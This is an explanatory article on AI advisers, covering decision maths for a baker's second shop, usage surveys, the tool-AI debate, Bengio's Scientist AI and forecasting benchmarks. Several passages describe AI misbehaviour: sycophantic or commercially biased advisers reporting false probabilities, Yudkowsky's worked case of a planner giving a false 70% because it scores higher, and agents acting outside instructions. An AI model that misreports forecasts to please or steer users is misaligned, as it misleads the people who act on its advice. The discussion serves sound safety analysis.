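# Planning by AI advice: whether an AI can be a trusted adviser, and what makes its advice reliable

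## What an AI adviser does and what reliable advice means

An AI adviser is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that gives forecasts, recommendations or plans to a person, who then decides what to do. People consult these systems about their health, work and money, and firms and governments consult them about what is likely to happen and how to respond. Most AI advisers today run on a large language model, an AI system that learns from text and answers in ordinary language. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are well-known examples. Whether anyone should plan by such advice depends on the adviser, the person and the decision.

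Suppose a baker is thinking of opening a second shop. She will gain 60,000 if it succeeds and lose 40,000 if it fails. An AI adviser estimates the chance of success at 70%.

Call the chance of success p. If she opens, her expected gain (the average result over many shops with the same chance) is:

60,000 × p − 40,000 × (1 − p) = 100,000 × p − 40,000

If she stays with one shop, she gains and loses nothing. The two options have the same expected gain when p is 40,000 divided by 100,000, or 40%, so the second shop is worth opening only if p is above 40%. At 70%, the expected gain from opening it is 30,000.

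The baker should open if the true chance is above 40%, so she only needs the adviser's estimate to fall on the correct side of that threshold. Whether the true chance is 70% or 55% makes no difference to her decision. An estimate that is 25 points off can still lead her to the right choice, while one that is only five points off can lead her to open when she shouldn't, for example if the adviser says 43% and the true chance is 38%.

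The calculation also assumes that she cares only about the average result. A baker who would have to close her first shop to cover the loss might count each unit lost as heavily as two units gained. Her break-even point is then 80,000 divided by 140,000, or about 57%. The adviser has to learn from her how heavily she weighs losses, because a forecast of the shop's prospects doesn't include that.

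### Forecasts, recommendations and plans

A forecast is a statement of what is likely to happen, a recommendation is advice to take a particular option, and a plan is an ordered set of steps towards a goal. In the example, the forecast is the 70% and the recommendation is to open the shop. The plan might be to sign a lease, upgrade the electricity supply, install the ovens, train two new staff and open in September, ahead of the Christmas trade.

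Forecasts, recommendations and plans need different kinds of checking. If an adviser gives a shop a 70% chance of success, that one shop's outcome cannot show whether the forecast was right, because three in ten such shops should fail. The adviser's 70% forecasts are well calibrated if about 70% of them come true. A recommendation combines a forecast with the gains, losses and wishes of the person asking, so a forecast of 50% should lead to "open" for a baker whose break-even point is 40% and "do not open" for one whose break-even point is 57%. An adviser that gives only the recommendation hides the probability it is based on. Errors in a plan can be easier to see, such as scheduling the ovens to run before somebody has upgraded the supply.

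Wang and Liu (2025), in *Your plan may succeed, but what about failure?*, distinguish between not knowing what results one's efforts will bring (outcome uncertainty) and not knowing which steps to take (action uncertainty). Forecasts address outcome uncertainty and plans address action uncertainty, so advice that helps with one may not help with the other. The researchers observed 14 people planning long-term goals with ChatGPT and then interviewed them. ChatGPT broke large goals into manageable steps and suggested ideas, but its plans were often generic or idealised, and participants had to adapt and verify them. General or overconfident advice sometimes left participants less certain than before. Because the study was small and most participants were frequent ChatGPT users, it is better evidence that these problems can occur than of how common they are.

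The review article *Advice from artificial intelligence* (2024) defines advice as communication about a future action, with real or apparent intent to guide the person who will take it. It distinguishes advisory AI from systems that carry out actions themselves, and from an intermediate case in which the system acts unless a human overseer overrides it. If the baker's system signs the lease, it is no longer an adviser in this sense, even if she could have stopped it.

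### Reliability and reliance

An adviser's reliability is the degree to which its forecasts, recommendations and plans prove sound. Reliance means that the user acts on the advice. Either can change without the other. A developer may improve a system that its users continue to ignore, or users may start relying on a system that has not improved.

How much people rely on advice also differs from how much they say they trust it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked participants to decide on a donation after discussing it with an AI chatbot, after discussing it with another person, or without advice, and gave them incentives to choose as they really wished. Participants judged the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers (and more sycophantic), yet donation decisions did not differ between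 the three conditions. Ratings of trust are therefore a poor substitute for observing what people do, though the result does not show that people discount AI advice in particular, since human advice made no difference either. Trust can also rise for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. *Advice from artificial intelligence* reports that people see AI advisers with a human-like appearance as more trustworthy than mechanical-looking ones.

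Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without checking it enough. A baker shows it if she signs the lease because of the adviser's 70% estimate without asking whether the adviser had the rent figure. She could also make the opposite error and reject good advice because it came from a machine. That may harm her just as much, and it is harder to notice because no one can see how the shop would have done.

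Advice can be right even when the plan fails. If the shop's chance of success really was 70% and it fails, the baker had bad luck, and her reliance on the advice was still appropriate. The fair way to judge the advice is by whether it was sound on the evidence available when she took it, or by how such advice turns out over many cases.

### What has to hold for advice to help

Taking advice leaves the baker better off only if the forecast is sound, the plan is workable, the adviser is honest, the baker weighs the advice well, and following it helps. A failure at any one of these points can spoil the result.

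If the adviser forecasts a 70% chance and the true chance is 30%, she opens a shop believing that her expected gain is 30,000, when she has an expected loss of 10,000.

An accurate forecast does not make up for an unworkable plan. The adviser's 70% chance of success was for a shop that opens on time with working ovens. If the plan has the ovens installed before the electrician comes, and the shop stays shut through December, its chance of success may well be under 40%, even though 70% was correct for a properly managed opening.

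Dishonesty does similar damage, but it pushes advice in a particular direction, while ordinary errors may fall on either side of the truth. A sycophantic adviser, meaning one that tells users what pleases them at the expense of what is true or good for them, errs towards whatever the baker hopes to hear. An adviser that serves a property company errs towards signing the lease. If the system's best estimate is 35% but it reports 70%, an expected loss of 5,000 looks like a gain of 30,000. Good scores on test questions in which nobody has a stake would not reveal this.

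If the baker dismisses a sound estimate of 70% out of hand, she gives up an expected 30,000. But she may have just heard that a supermarket with its own bakery will open across the road, which the adviser had no way of knowing. If she follows the advice anyway, she ignores the one fact that might have brought the chance below 40%.

Finally, the advice has to leave her better off than she would have been without it. The break-even sum compared the new shop with doing nothing. Suppose she could put the same money and hours into her existing shop for a guaranteed gain of 35,000. Opening the second shop would then leave her 5,000 worse off on average, even with an accurate forecast, a workable plan, an honest adviser and careful judgement. And if she had already decided to open it, good advice to do so would not make her any better off.

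If each of the five requirements held in nine cases out of ten, independently of the others, all five would hold in only about 59% of cases (0.9⁵). These figures are only illustrative, and in practice the failures are unlikely to be independent. Some may even cancel out. For example, an adviser may overstate every chance by 20 points while a baker has learned to subtract 20 points. When the true chance is 50%, the adviser gives 70%, she reads it as 50%, and she rightly opens. If the developer then corrects the system without telling her, it gives 50%, she reads it as 30%, and she doesn't open, giving up an expected 10,000. A test of the adviser alone would show that it had become more reliable but not that the result was worse.

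### How a language model comes to give advice

Developers first train a large language model on a large body of text. The model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a passage, and the training program adjusts it to reduce the error. The text includes business guides, medical leaflets and answers on internet forums, so the model picks up facts about small shops and the form that advice usually takes. Developers then collect people's ratings of the model's answers and adjust it to produce the kind of answers people rate highly. They also train it on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems or programs that must pass a test, and reward it for getting them right.

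This scheme does not suit the baker's question well. A rater who reads that her shop has a 70% chance of succeeding cannot know whether it will, so they will probably rate the answer on how sensible and agreeable it seems. An automatic check needs a known outcome, and her shop has none yet. Unless developers also train the model on forecasts whose outcomes they know, it may learn to give fluent advice of a kind that no one has compared with results.

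Developers can also train a model directly on giving advice, as Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes. The company identified how users push back on Claude's relationship advice, such as by criticising its first assessment or supplying a lot of one-sided detail. It built artificial scenarios from these patterns and had Claude produce two responses to each. A separate copy of Claude, with no human rater, then graded how well the responses kept to Anthropic's written principles for the model's behaviour. The grades measured Claude's conduct in the conversation and could not measure whether the advice worked out for anyone.

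### How many people ask, and about what

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, found that 49% used AI chatbots, up from 33% in 2024. One in five adults, or about two in five chatbot users, said they used chatbots to get medical advice. The same share of adults used them for information on diet and fitness, and one in ten for emotional support or advice. Advice on voting is much rarer. Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026) found that 8% of adults were using chatbots for information on that year's elections, and 40% of that group, or roughly 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions on how to vote.

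AI companies' data show what people type, whereas surveys show what they remember or admit to. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) estimated that about 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing together made up nearly 80% of conversations. United Nations University's summary of ChatGPT usage data, *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, lists practical guidance as the most common topic, at 29%. It also classes 49% of messages as "asking", which OpenAI (2026) defines as seeking information or advice to be better informed or make better decisions. OpenAI's research team carried out the 2025 study with an outside economist, so the figures depend largely on the company's data access and automated classification.

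OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), which covers the second quarter of 2026, reports more than one billion users and still lists practical guidance among the leading uses. People were more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT produce something for them at work as outside work, where asking remained the largest category. The data exclude accounts that organisations manage, so they provide little evidence about how firms and governments take advice.

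Anthropic's count is far lower because its definition is narrower. Anthropic sampled one million Claude conversations from March and April 2026, reduced them to about 639,000 by filtering for unique users, and looked for people asking what they specifically should do in their personal lives. A question about how long to prove a sourdough loaf would plausibly count as practical guidance in OpenAI's data but would not count here. About 38,000 conversations, or roughly 6%, qualified. Of these, 27% concerned health and wellness, 26% careers, 12% relationships and 11% personal finance. Claude's users are not a representative sample of the population, and an automated grader sorted the conversations.

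Some people ask much more often than these averages suggest. Of the 121 participants in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of reliance on AI advisers, 45% asked a chatbot for advice on personal decisions at least a few times a week, though 12% never did.

None of these counts measures reliance. Anthropic acknowledges that its transcripts cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom people would have asked instead. In 22% of the guidance conversations, people mentioned also seeking support from family, friends, professionals or digital sources. Others told Claude they had turned to AI because they could not reach or afford a professional, so without AI they might realistically get no advice.

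## Choosing whether the AI should answer, plan or act

The baker's adviser could give her only the 70% forecast. It could also recommend opening, write her a plan, or sign the lease and order the ovens itself. Whoever builds or buys such a system has to decide what it may do. If it only advises, a bad forecast does no harm until the baker acts on it, and she may spot the mistake first. If it can sign the lease, the same forecast could commit her to ten years' rent before she has a chance to check it.

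### Karnofsky's tool AI

The best-known argument for limiting an AI to giving advice comes from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. He made it in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the dangers of very capable AI. The Institute wanted to work out how to build an agent (an AI system that acts in the world to reach a goal) whose goals would be safe for people. In the part of the critique reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012), Karnofsky objected that the Institute had neglected a safer design, which he called tool AI.

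Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which considers several routes, scores each on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore the map. Google Maps has no goal that it could advance by tricking the driver, so Karnofsky saw no reason to expect it to do so.

Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as programs that both start by calculating which action would maximise some chosen measure, given the existing data. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool summarises the calculation for the user, including what the action would lead to and which other actions scored well. Karnofsky thought that programmers could nearly always choose which of these the program does. For example, Watson, the IBM system that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could just as well have displayed its candidate answers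 with a score for each.

He also distinguished a tool from an oracle, an AI built only to answer questions. In his reading, the Institute's writers imagined an oracle as a dangerous agent locked in a box, or as an agent whose goal was to answer helpfully. A tool would have no goal of its own. It might misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but that would be an ordinary error.

Karnofsky had already sketched the program in an email to Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In the correspondence, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), it runs roughly as follows:

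1. Work out from the user's request what counts as a good result, and turn that into a scoring rule.
2. Take a possible action and predict its outcome from a fixed set of data.
3. Score the outcome, and keep the action if it beats the best so far.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no actions are left.
5. Report the best action.

Suppose the baker asks for the option with the highest expected gain. The program scores doing nothing at 0, opening the second shop at 30,000 and investing in her existing shop at 35,000, so it reports that last option. A good report would also show her that the second shop scored only 5,000 lower, and let her change the scoring rule if she would accept that smaller gain for the chance to expand. To turn the program into an agent, a programmer only has to replace "report" with "carry out" in step 5.

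Karnofsky was not highly confident that intelligence always separates into considering, scoring and acting. Language models partly support the idea, because the same model can display a plan to a person or pass commands to other software, and the developer decides which. However, the considering and scoring happen inside a very large network, where nobody can read them as they could in his five steps.

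### Objections to tool AI

Tallinn's main objection was that someone could easily turn the planner back into an agent by adding a loop that asks for the best next action, carries it out and asks again. Tallinn imagined a loop that kept asking which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky answered that such an extension would be trivial "probably though not definitely"; he had some doubt because a program that can only send data might achieve less than a well-funded person. He also thought that few reasonable people would want to connect a planner to the controls.

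Developers now routinely run language models in a loop, in which software passes the model's proposed action to a web browser or another program, returns the result and asks for the next action. Tallinn was right that this would be easy. A planner may still be safer without the loop, but only until someone adds it.

Tallinn also worried that a sufficiently powerful program, faced with a very hard question, might try to obtain more computing power while working out its predictions. Karnofsky replied that people predict the results of actions without performing them, and that a program could do the same with fixed data. If it needed more data, it could explain why and leave the decision to its user. Many current AI advisers already depart from this design by searching the web before they answer, although reading public pages is a mild kind of action.

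Both men accepted that a powerful planner would be dangerous in the wrong hands. Karnofsky worried more about a person using one to seize power than about a runaway loop. He thought a planner would be safe with a well-meaning user who accepted checks by other people.

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Institute, focused on the step that Karnofsky had called "report". He argued that the instruction to only make suggestions is "just more English" until someone specifies how the program chooses what to tell the user. If the program scores its possible reports by the results they lead to, a false report can score highest.

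For example, suppose the second shop's true chance of success is 50%. The baker counts losses twice as heavily as gains, so she will open it only if the chance is above 57%, but the scoring rule counts only money. If the program reports 50%, she stays with one shop and the score is 0. If it reports 70%, she opens the second shop, and her expected gain is 10,000. The program will therefore report the false 70% because it has the higher score, even without any aim of deceiving her.

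Yudkowsky warned that scoring reports by their accuracy can go wrong too, because some forecasts cause the outcomes they predict. If the adviser predicts that the shop will fail and the baker's bank sees the prediction, the bank may refuse the loan, causing the shop to fail.

As Karnofsky wrote it, his program avoids both problems because it scores the baker's actions and then shows the highest-scoring one in a fixed display. A fixed display works for a route on a map, but a complicated plan needs an explanation suited to the reader, and something has to select that explanation. Language models write a new explanation every time, and developers train them partly on how people rate the answers. That comes close to scoring reports by their effect on the reader, so researchers look for reward schemes under which honest answers score best.

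People may also be unable to understand a plan even when the AI describes it honestly. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue could justify a pawn move only with a search through a vast number of possible continuations. Yudkowsky's other example was a planner that recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer. No person can verify that the protein will fold as the planner claims, so a user who approves the plan has to trust the planner.

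This objection is strongest for decisions that people can make only once. A laboratory can produce a small amount of the protein and test it without understanding why the planner chose it. The baker could run a market stall in the new neighbourhood for a month before she signs anything. A government deciding whether to enter a war cannot run a comparable trial, so it depends much more on understanding the reasoning.

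Finally, agents save money. Karnofsky had argued that nearly all software works by making suggestions to people. Yudkowsky replied that most software acts without human approval. A car adjusts its fuel mixture without the driver's input, and trading programs place orders far faster than any person could approve them. Tallinn expected that groups with competing planners would want to reduce how long their systems waited for a human. In Fortune (2026), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio called the pressure to automate work and reduce costs "irresistible".

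Karnofsky answered that anyone who released a powerful agent to get ahead would be ignoring ordinary caution, and that the remedy was security against such people. That may fit a reckless laboratory, but much of the pressure to use agents comes from sensible decisions, such as a bakery chain letting software order its flour because this is cheaper. Yudkowsky did not rule out that a planning oracle might be the best design, but he objected to people treating it as an obvious solution when nobody had worked out how to build one safely.

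### Forecasts, scenarios and briefings on demand

Recent supporters of AI advice mostly argue that people make avoidable mistakes because good analysis is slow and expensive, and that AI could make it cheap. They rely less on the claim that a tool cannot have goals.

In *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, recommends speeding up tools that help people foresee problems, coordinate with each other and deal with particular dangers. A single group can build a useful tool on its own, whereas delaying a dangerous technology usually requires many parties to agree. Having a tool for spotting a danger even a few months sooner might matter if it is then ready before the danger arrives. Forethought acknowledges that some coordination tools could help a small group gain power over everyone else.

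Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) on strategic awareness includes a design for a tool that would produce forecasts on demand. A user asks an ordinary question, such as whether a neighbourhood is about to decline. The system turns it into precise questions with checkable answers. For each one, it looks up how often similar things have happened, searches for recent information and estimates a probability. It then explains how its questions might differ from what the user had in mind. The explanation matters because a neighbourhood could keep its population and still lose the customers who buy bread.

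A second tool would run scenarios. The user describes a situation and a possible action, and the system identifies the main people and forces involved. It simulates their decisions step by step, with a "game master" program determining the result of each one. After hundreds of runs, it reports which outcomes were common and where small changes made a large difference. This could show the baker a possibility she had missed, such as her best employee leaving to manage the competitor's shop. The outcome frequencies are much harder to trust, because any bias in the game master affects every run and nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until then.

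A companion note, Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026) on personal decision support, describes an adviser for individuals that would prepare a briefing on the main options, the interests of the people involved and the important uncertainties. The user could expand any part. A related system would ask questions to help people work out what they want, and another would warn them when they were about to do something they might seriously regret. The note says the aim is usually to inform people's decisions, not to make decisions for them. It also says that closely related tools could manipulate people, and that current models do worse when the right advice depends heavily on the details of a situation.

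These are designs rather than results, and Forethought describes the personal note as rough. It thinks basic versions are feasible now but expects governments and companies to be the main early users, which could widen existing advantages. If better forecasts require more computing power, a property company could afford better ones than the baker who rents from it.

In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Ben Goldhaber applies the idea to whole societies and argues that AI advisers could help humanity avoid a dangerous race to build ever more capable AI. People would have to trust the advisers, the advisers would have to deserve that trust by using reliable methods for finding the truth, and different advisers would need enough common ground to accept each other's reasoning. If a race was dangerous, people everywhere would then hear so from an adviser they trusted and know that others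 were hearing the same.

Most of the difficulty lies in meeting those conditions, as Goldhaber recognises. The obstacles he lists are flattery, the political and commercial biases of developers, false claims to have built a truthful system, and the possibility that careful advisers take longer to build than merely clever ones. Governments that agree on the facts may also disagree on what to do. Two governments may both learn that a race is dangerous for everyone, while each still prefers racing to letting the other win. Good advice ends the race if one of them had misjudged its own interests. Otherwise they need an agreement that each can verify. Goldhaber expects the advisers to help design one, though this is harder than giving truthful advice.

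### Bengio's Scientist AI

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) returned to Karnofsky's original aim of building a very capable system without goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, they proposed a "Scientist AI" with two parts. A world model generates theories to explain the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. They suggested using it for scientific research, for checking the actions that AI agents propose, and for helping to build more capable AI safely.

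They also proposed a remedy for forecasts that make themselves true. The system can answer as if it did not exist, or as if its answer had no effect on the world. The baker's forecast would then leave out the bank's reaction to it. But if the bank will see the forecast, she may want to know what happens once it does.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) developed the design at LawZero, a nonprofit research organisation in Montreal, and describe it in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They call the predictor "disinterested" because training gives it no stake in the effects of its predictions. The design changes both the data and the training.

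The data record claims separately from facts. If a property website states that shops on a street always do well, the system records that the website made this claim on a certain date. The predictor separately assigns a probability to whether shops there do well. An ordinary language model learns to continue text like the website's, whereas this predictor should learn to explain why someone wrote it.

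Training then moves the predictor towards the probabilities that follow from its starting assumptions and the data. It never rewards a prediction for what happens after someone uses it, such as the user liking the answer or the answer leading to a good outcome. Rewarding good outcomes produced the false 70% in the baker's case.

A separate guardrail decides whether to release each answer. It uses the predictor to compare the odds of a specified harm if the system answers with the odds if it stays silent:

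excess = ln(odds of harm if it answers) − ln(odds of harm if it stays silent)

The system withholds the answer if the excess is above a threshold. Suppose the chance of harm is 2% with the answer and 1% without it. The excess is then about 0.70, so the system would withhold the answer at a threshold of 0.5 and give it at a threshold of 1.

The guardrail's obvious weakness is that it relies on the predictor it is supposed to guard. But the researchers prove that, under their assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To get past the guardrail, a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Very few possible predictors do that, and training does not reward it.

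LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents the work as a fundamental shift in the development of safe AI, but the paper itself is more modest. It states what sorting claims from facts must achieve but gives no finished method. The proof also doesn't cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse. The guarantee would still hold if a disinterested predictor with poor data on bakeries gave the baker 70% when the true chance was 30%. Wiblin (2026) reports that critics doubt the approach would be technically sound in practice and worry that it might arrive too late to matter.

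Scientist AI may not be limited to advice either. The researchers say developers can use the predictor as part of an agent if the agency sits in separate code that people can inspect. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the same mathematics could produce an agent with similar guarantees. If that works, it would weaken the case for limiting AI to advice, because the safety would come from how developers trained the system. Scientist AI is still a research programme, and nobody can buy one yet.

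### How far the AI should go

Whether a system already on the market should answer, plan or act depends on what a person can check at each stage and how long the checking takes. The table uses the baker's second shop as its example.

| What the AI does | What the baker can check before anything happens | What it costs in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Answers her questions | The estimate and the evidence for it | She makes the decision and does all the work |
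| Recommends an option | Whether it suits her own gains, losses and wishes, if the adviser shows the probability | She does all the work once she has decided |
| Writes a plan | Each step and the order of the steps, if she can follow them | She carries out the steps |
| Acts with her approval | The action in front of her, though perhaps not what it leads to | Work stops until she replies |
| Acts alone | Only the limits she set in advance | Almost nothing |

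Moving down the table saves her time but makes her checking worse, and the sharpest drop comes at approval. A plan shows her the lease, the electrician and the ovens together, so she can see that the ovens come too early. A system that asks for approval one action at a time may show her the oven order on Monday and the electrician's booking on Thursday. Each looks reasonable on its own, so she may never see the mistake.

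The number of requests matters as well. If the system asks her to approve 200 actions a day and each takes two minutes to check properly, she needs more than six and a half hours. If she spends five seconds on each, she finishes in about 17 minutes but approves almost everything unread. She would do better to check 20 important actions and let the system handle the rest within a spending limit.

A limit helps only if the system keeps to it, and some AI agents acted outside their instructions in 2026. An adviser that can only display text cannot place an order or sign a lease, even if it is dishonest or inaccurate. This is the main benefit of limiting an AI to advice, as long as the system really has no way to act.

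The restriction protects much less against bad advice. A person who always follows the adviser's recommendations gives it nearly as much influence as an agent would have, only with a delay. The restriction also doesn't stop a user with harmful aims from following a very effective plan.

The delay is most useful when an action is expensive to reverse and the person has some way to check it. Signing a ten-year lease meets both conditions, so the baker should keep that decision even if the adviser has a good record. Ordering flour meets neither condition strongly, since a wrong order costs little and she learns of it within days. Karnofsky suggested a similar approach to letting a tool collect its own data, in which people stop reviewing particular steps once experience has shown that those steps work without review. The baker could let the system reorder flour after a few months of correct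 suggestions, but she would learn nothing from those months about how well it chooses premises.

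## Checking whether the adviser's probabilities can be believed

To judge whether she can believe her adviser's 70%, the baker needs to see how its other forecasts turned out. If the shops it gives a 70% chance succeed only 35% of the time, her expected gain of 30,000 is really an expected loss of 5,000, and she couldn't tell that from the adviser's answer.

### Scoring a record of forecasts

Anyone with a spreadsheet can check an adviser's probabilities:

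1. Write each question so that two people would later agree on the answer. "Will the shop succeed?" is too vague, but the accounts can settle "Will the shop make a profit in its second year?"
2. Record the adviser's probability before anyone knows the outcome, and keep every forecast, including the bad ones.
3. When the outcome comes in, enter 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.
4. Group the forecasts by stated probability and work out what share of each group came true. The adviser is well calibrated if these shares match the stated probabilities.
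5. Compute the Brier score, which is the average of (forecast − outcome)². A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose an adviser makes ten forecasts at 90% and seven come true. Each success adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each failure adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, so the Brier score is (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.25. The adviser would have got the same score by saying 50% every time, and a better 0.21 by saying 70%. Squaring the errors penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so one failure at 90% adds as much to the total as 81 successes.

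Brier scores are only comparable between forecasters who answered the same questions. Someone who forecasts whether it will rain in a desert can score close to 0 without any skill by always giving rain a very low probability.

### How many forecasts are enough

Ten forecasts are too few to judge anyone. Even if an adviser's 90% forecasts really do come true 90% of the time, seven or fewer out of ten will come true in about 7% of such batches. For n independent forecasts at probability p, the usual 95% margin of error is:

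margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

At 70%, 50 forecasts leave a margin of about 13 percentage points and 200 leave about 6.

The baker may not need 200 forecasts. If 35 of 50 forecasts at 70% came true, the true rate plausibly lies between 57% and 83%, well above her break-even point of 40%. A baker who counts losses twice as heavily breaks even at 57%, the bottom of that range, so she has reason to collect more forecasts.

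The formula assumes that the outcomes are independent. Fifty bakeries in one city may all struggle in the same recession, in which case their outcomes provide much less evidence than fifty unrelated events. An adviser's track record also becomes less useful when the developer replaces the underlying model.

### Why calibration is not enough

If 100 bakers each want to open a second shop and 60 would succeed, one adviser might give every baker a 60% chance of success. Another might give 50 of them a 90% chance, and 45 of those would succeed. It gives the other 50 a 30% chance, and 15 of those would succeed. Both advisers are perfectly calibrated, but the second is much more useful because its probabilities help distinguish good sites from bad ones.

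If every baker has the same gains and losses as ours, the first adviser leads all of them to open, for an average gain of 20,000. The second leads only the 50 with good prospects to open, and they gain an average of 50,000 each, or 25,000 per baker across the whole group.

The Brier score captures this difference because it has three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

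Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the shares that came true. Resolution measures how far those shares differ from the overall success rate (the base rate). Uncertainty depends only on the base rate, and here it is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Neither adviser has any calibration error. The first also has no resolution, so it scores 0.24, while the second has a resolution of 0.3² = 0.09 and scores 0.24 − 0.09 = 0.15.

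Calibration error is easier to correct than a lack of resolution. If outcomes that an adviser gives a 70% chance consistently happen 35% of the time, the baker can read 70% as 35% and stay with one shop. She can't make a similar correction if the adviser gives everyone the same number.

### AI forecasters against experts and crowds

Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts, and researchers often use them as the human standard for AI. ForecastBench, a continuously updated test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI models with superforecasters. Epoch AI explains that the test's questions concern events whose outcomes nobody knows yet, so no model can have seen the answers in training. A program generates the "dataset" questions from sources such as share prices and economic statistics. The "market" questions come from forecasting platforms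 and prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The gap between the leading system, from Cassi AI, and the superforecasters had a p-value of 0.41, meaning that two equally accurate forecasters would show a gap at least that large 41% of the time by chance. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. These often require judgement about one-off events, while dataset questions favour systems that can look up a lot of data quickly.

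The main weakness of the comparison is its data on human forecasters. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and uses statistics to estimate how they would do on today's questions. It says these estimates become less reliable over time, and it planned to collect a new round of predictions in autumn 2026.

Good Judgment, a firm that sells superforecasters' predictions, raised further objections in *Not So Fast*. The superforecasters in the 2024 round worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas the firm's own teams discuss and revise theirs. It also pointed out that an earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. The firm has an obvious interest in the outcome, but the point about copying matters for the baker because a system can score well by repeating a good market price, and no prediction market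 covers her second shop.

Market prices are also hard to beat. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench, covered 527 forecasters. Among those with enough resolved market questions to test, 442 did worse than the market price they had been given, and none beat it after a correction for the number of tests. The superforecasters' median forecast came close but did not beat it either.

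Some AI developers make money betting against the crowd. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the company FutureSearch had made 6% since June on a $100,000 portfolio at Kalshi, a prediction market. A developer at another company, Preseen, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. That was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, so it is poor evidence of what a typical AI forecaster could earn.

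Each season, the forecasting platform Metaculus has a team of ten professional forecasters, whom it calls Pros, answer some of the same questions as AI bots. The bots can't see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus then compares the Pros with a team of the ten best bots, chosen by their results on other questions.

On a yes/no question, the head-to-head score is 100 × ln(b/p), where b is the probability the bots gave to what happened and p is the probability the Pros gave it. A score of 0 means the teams did equally well. If the Pros gave 60% to what happened, the bots would score −20 by giving it about 49%, and −1.25 by giving it about 59%.

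| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros | Statistically clear win for the Pros |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The spring 2026 comparison used 99 questions, and Metaculus put the 95% range for the bots' score at −4.87 to 2.37. The bots did worse than the Pros on yes/no questions (−2.51) and multiple-choice questions (−5.02) but better on questions that asked for a number (3.47). There were only nine multiple-choice questions, so the differences between types may be due to chance.

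The summer gap was smaller still. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported a p-value of 0.935, so the data give no reason to think either team was better. Individual Pros still took the top four places and six of the top ten. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far below the team of the ten best bots, so an AI forecaster picked at random probably won't be as accurate as the leaders.

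On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs finished second and fifth. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond the passengers of a cruise ship. Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning bot, estimated that he had spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

The Cup is weaker evidence than the team comparison. The Hindustan Times report notes that the Cup's human entrants are not necessarily the world's best. Participants also earned more points the longer they stayed close to the right answer, which probably favours a program that can check the news all day. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with Preseen, likens recent tournament results to exhibition matches.

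The results suggest that the best AI forecasters roughly match expert humans on questions that resolve within a few months. The baker's chatbot may be less accurate, because the leading systems run several searches, combine forecasts from different models and adjust the result. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of Metaculus's analyses and outside research, found that in autumn 2025 the top five systems beat a simple version of their model by 5 to 11 points per question. It equated this lead with about nine months of progress in the models. Specialised AI forecasts are affordable. FutureSearch takes about ten minutes and charges a few dollars, while a forecast from human superforecasters can take a week and cost over $10,000.

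### The confidence that language models state

If an adviser says the shop will "probably" succeed, the baker can't score the forecast, because one reader may take "probably" to mean 55% and another 85%. She should ask for a number, though it may be just as unreliable as the word.

Forethought says current language models are inconsistently calibrated and often cannot detect when a question is unlike those in their training data. This is a particular problem for important decisions, because many of them have few close precedents.

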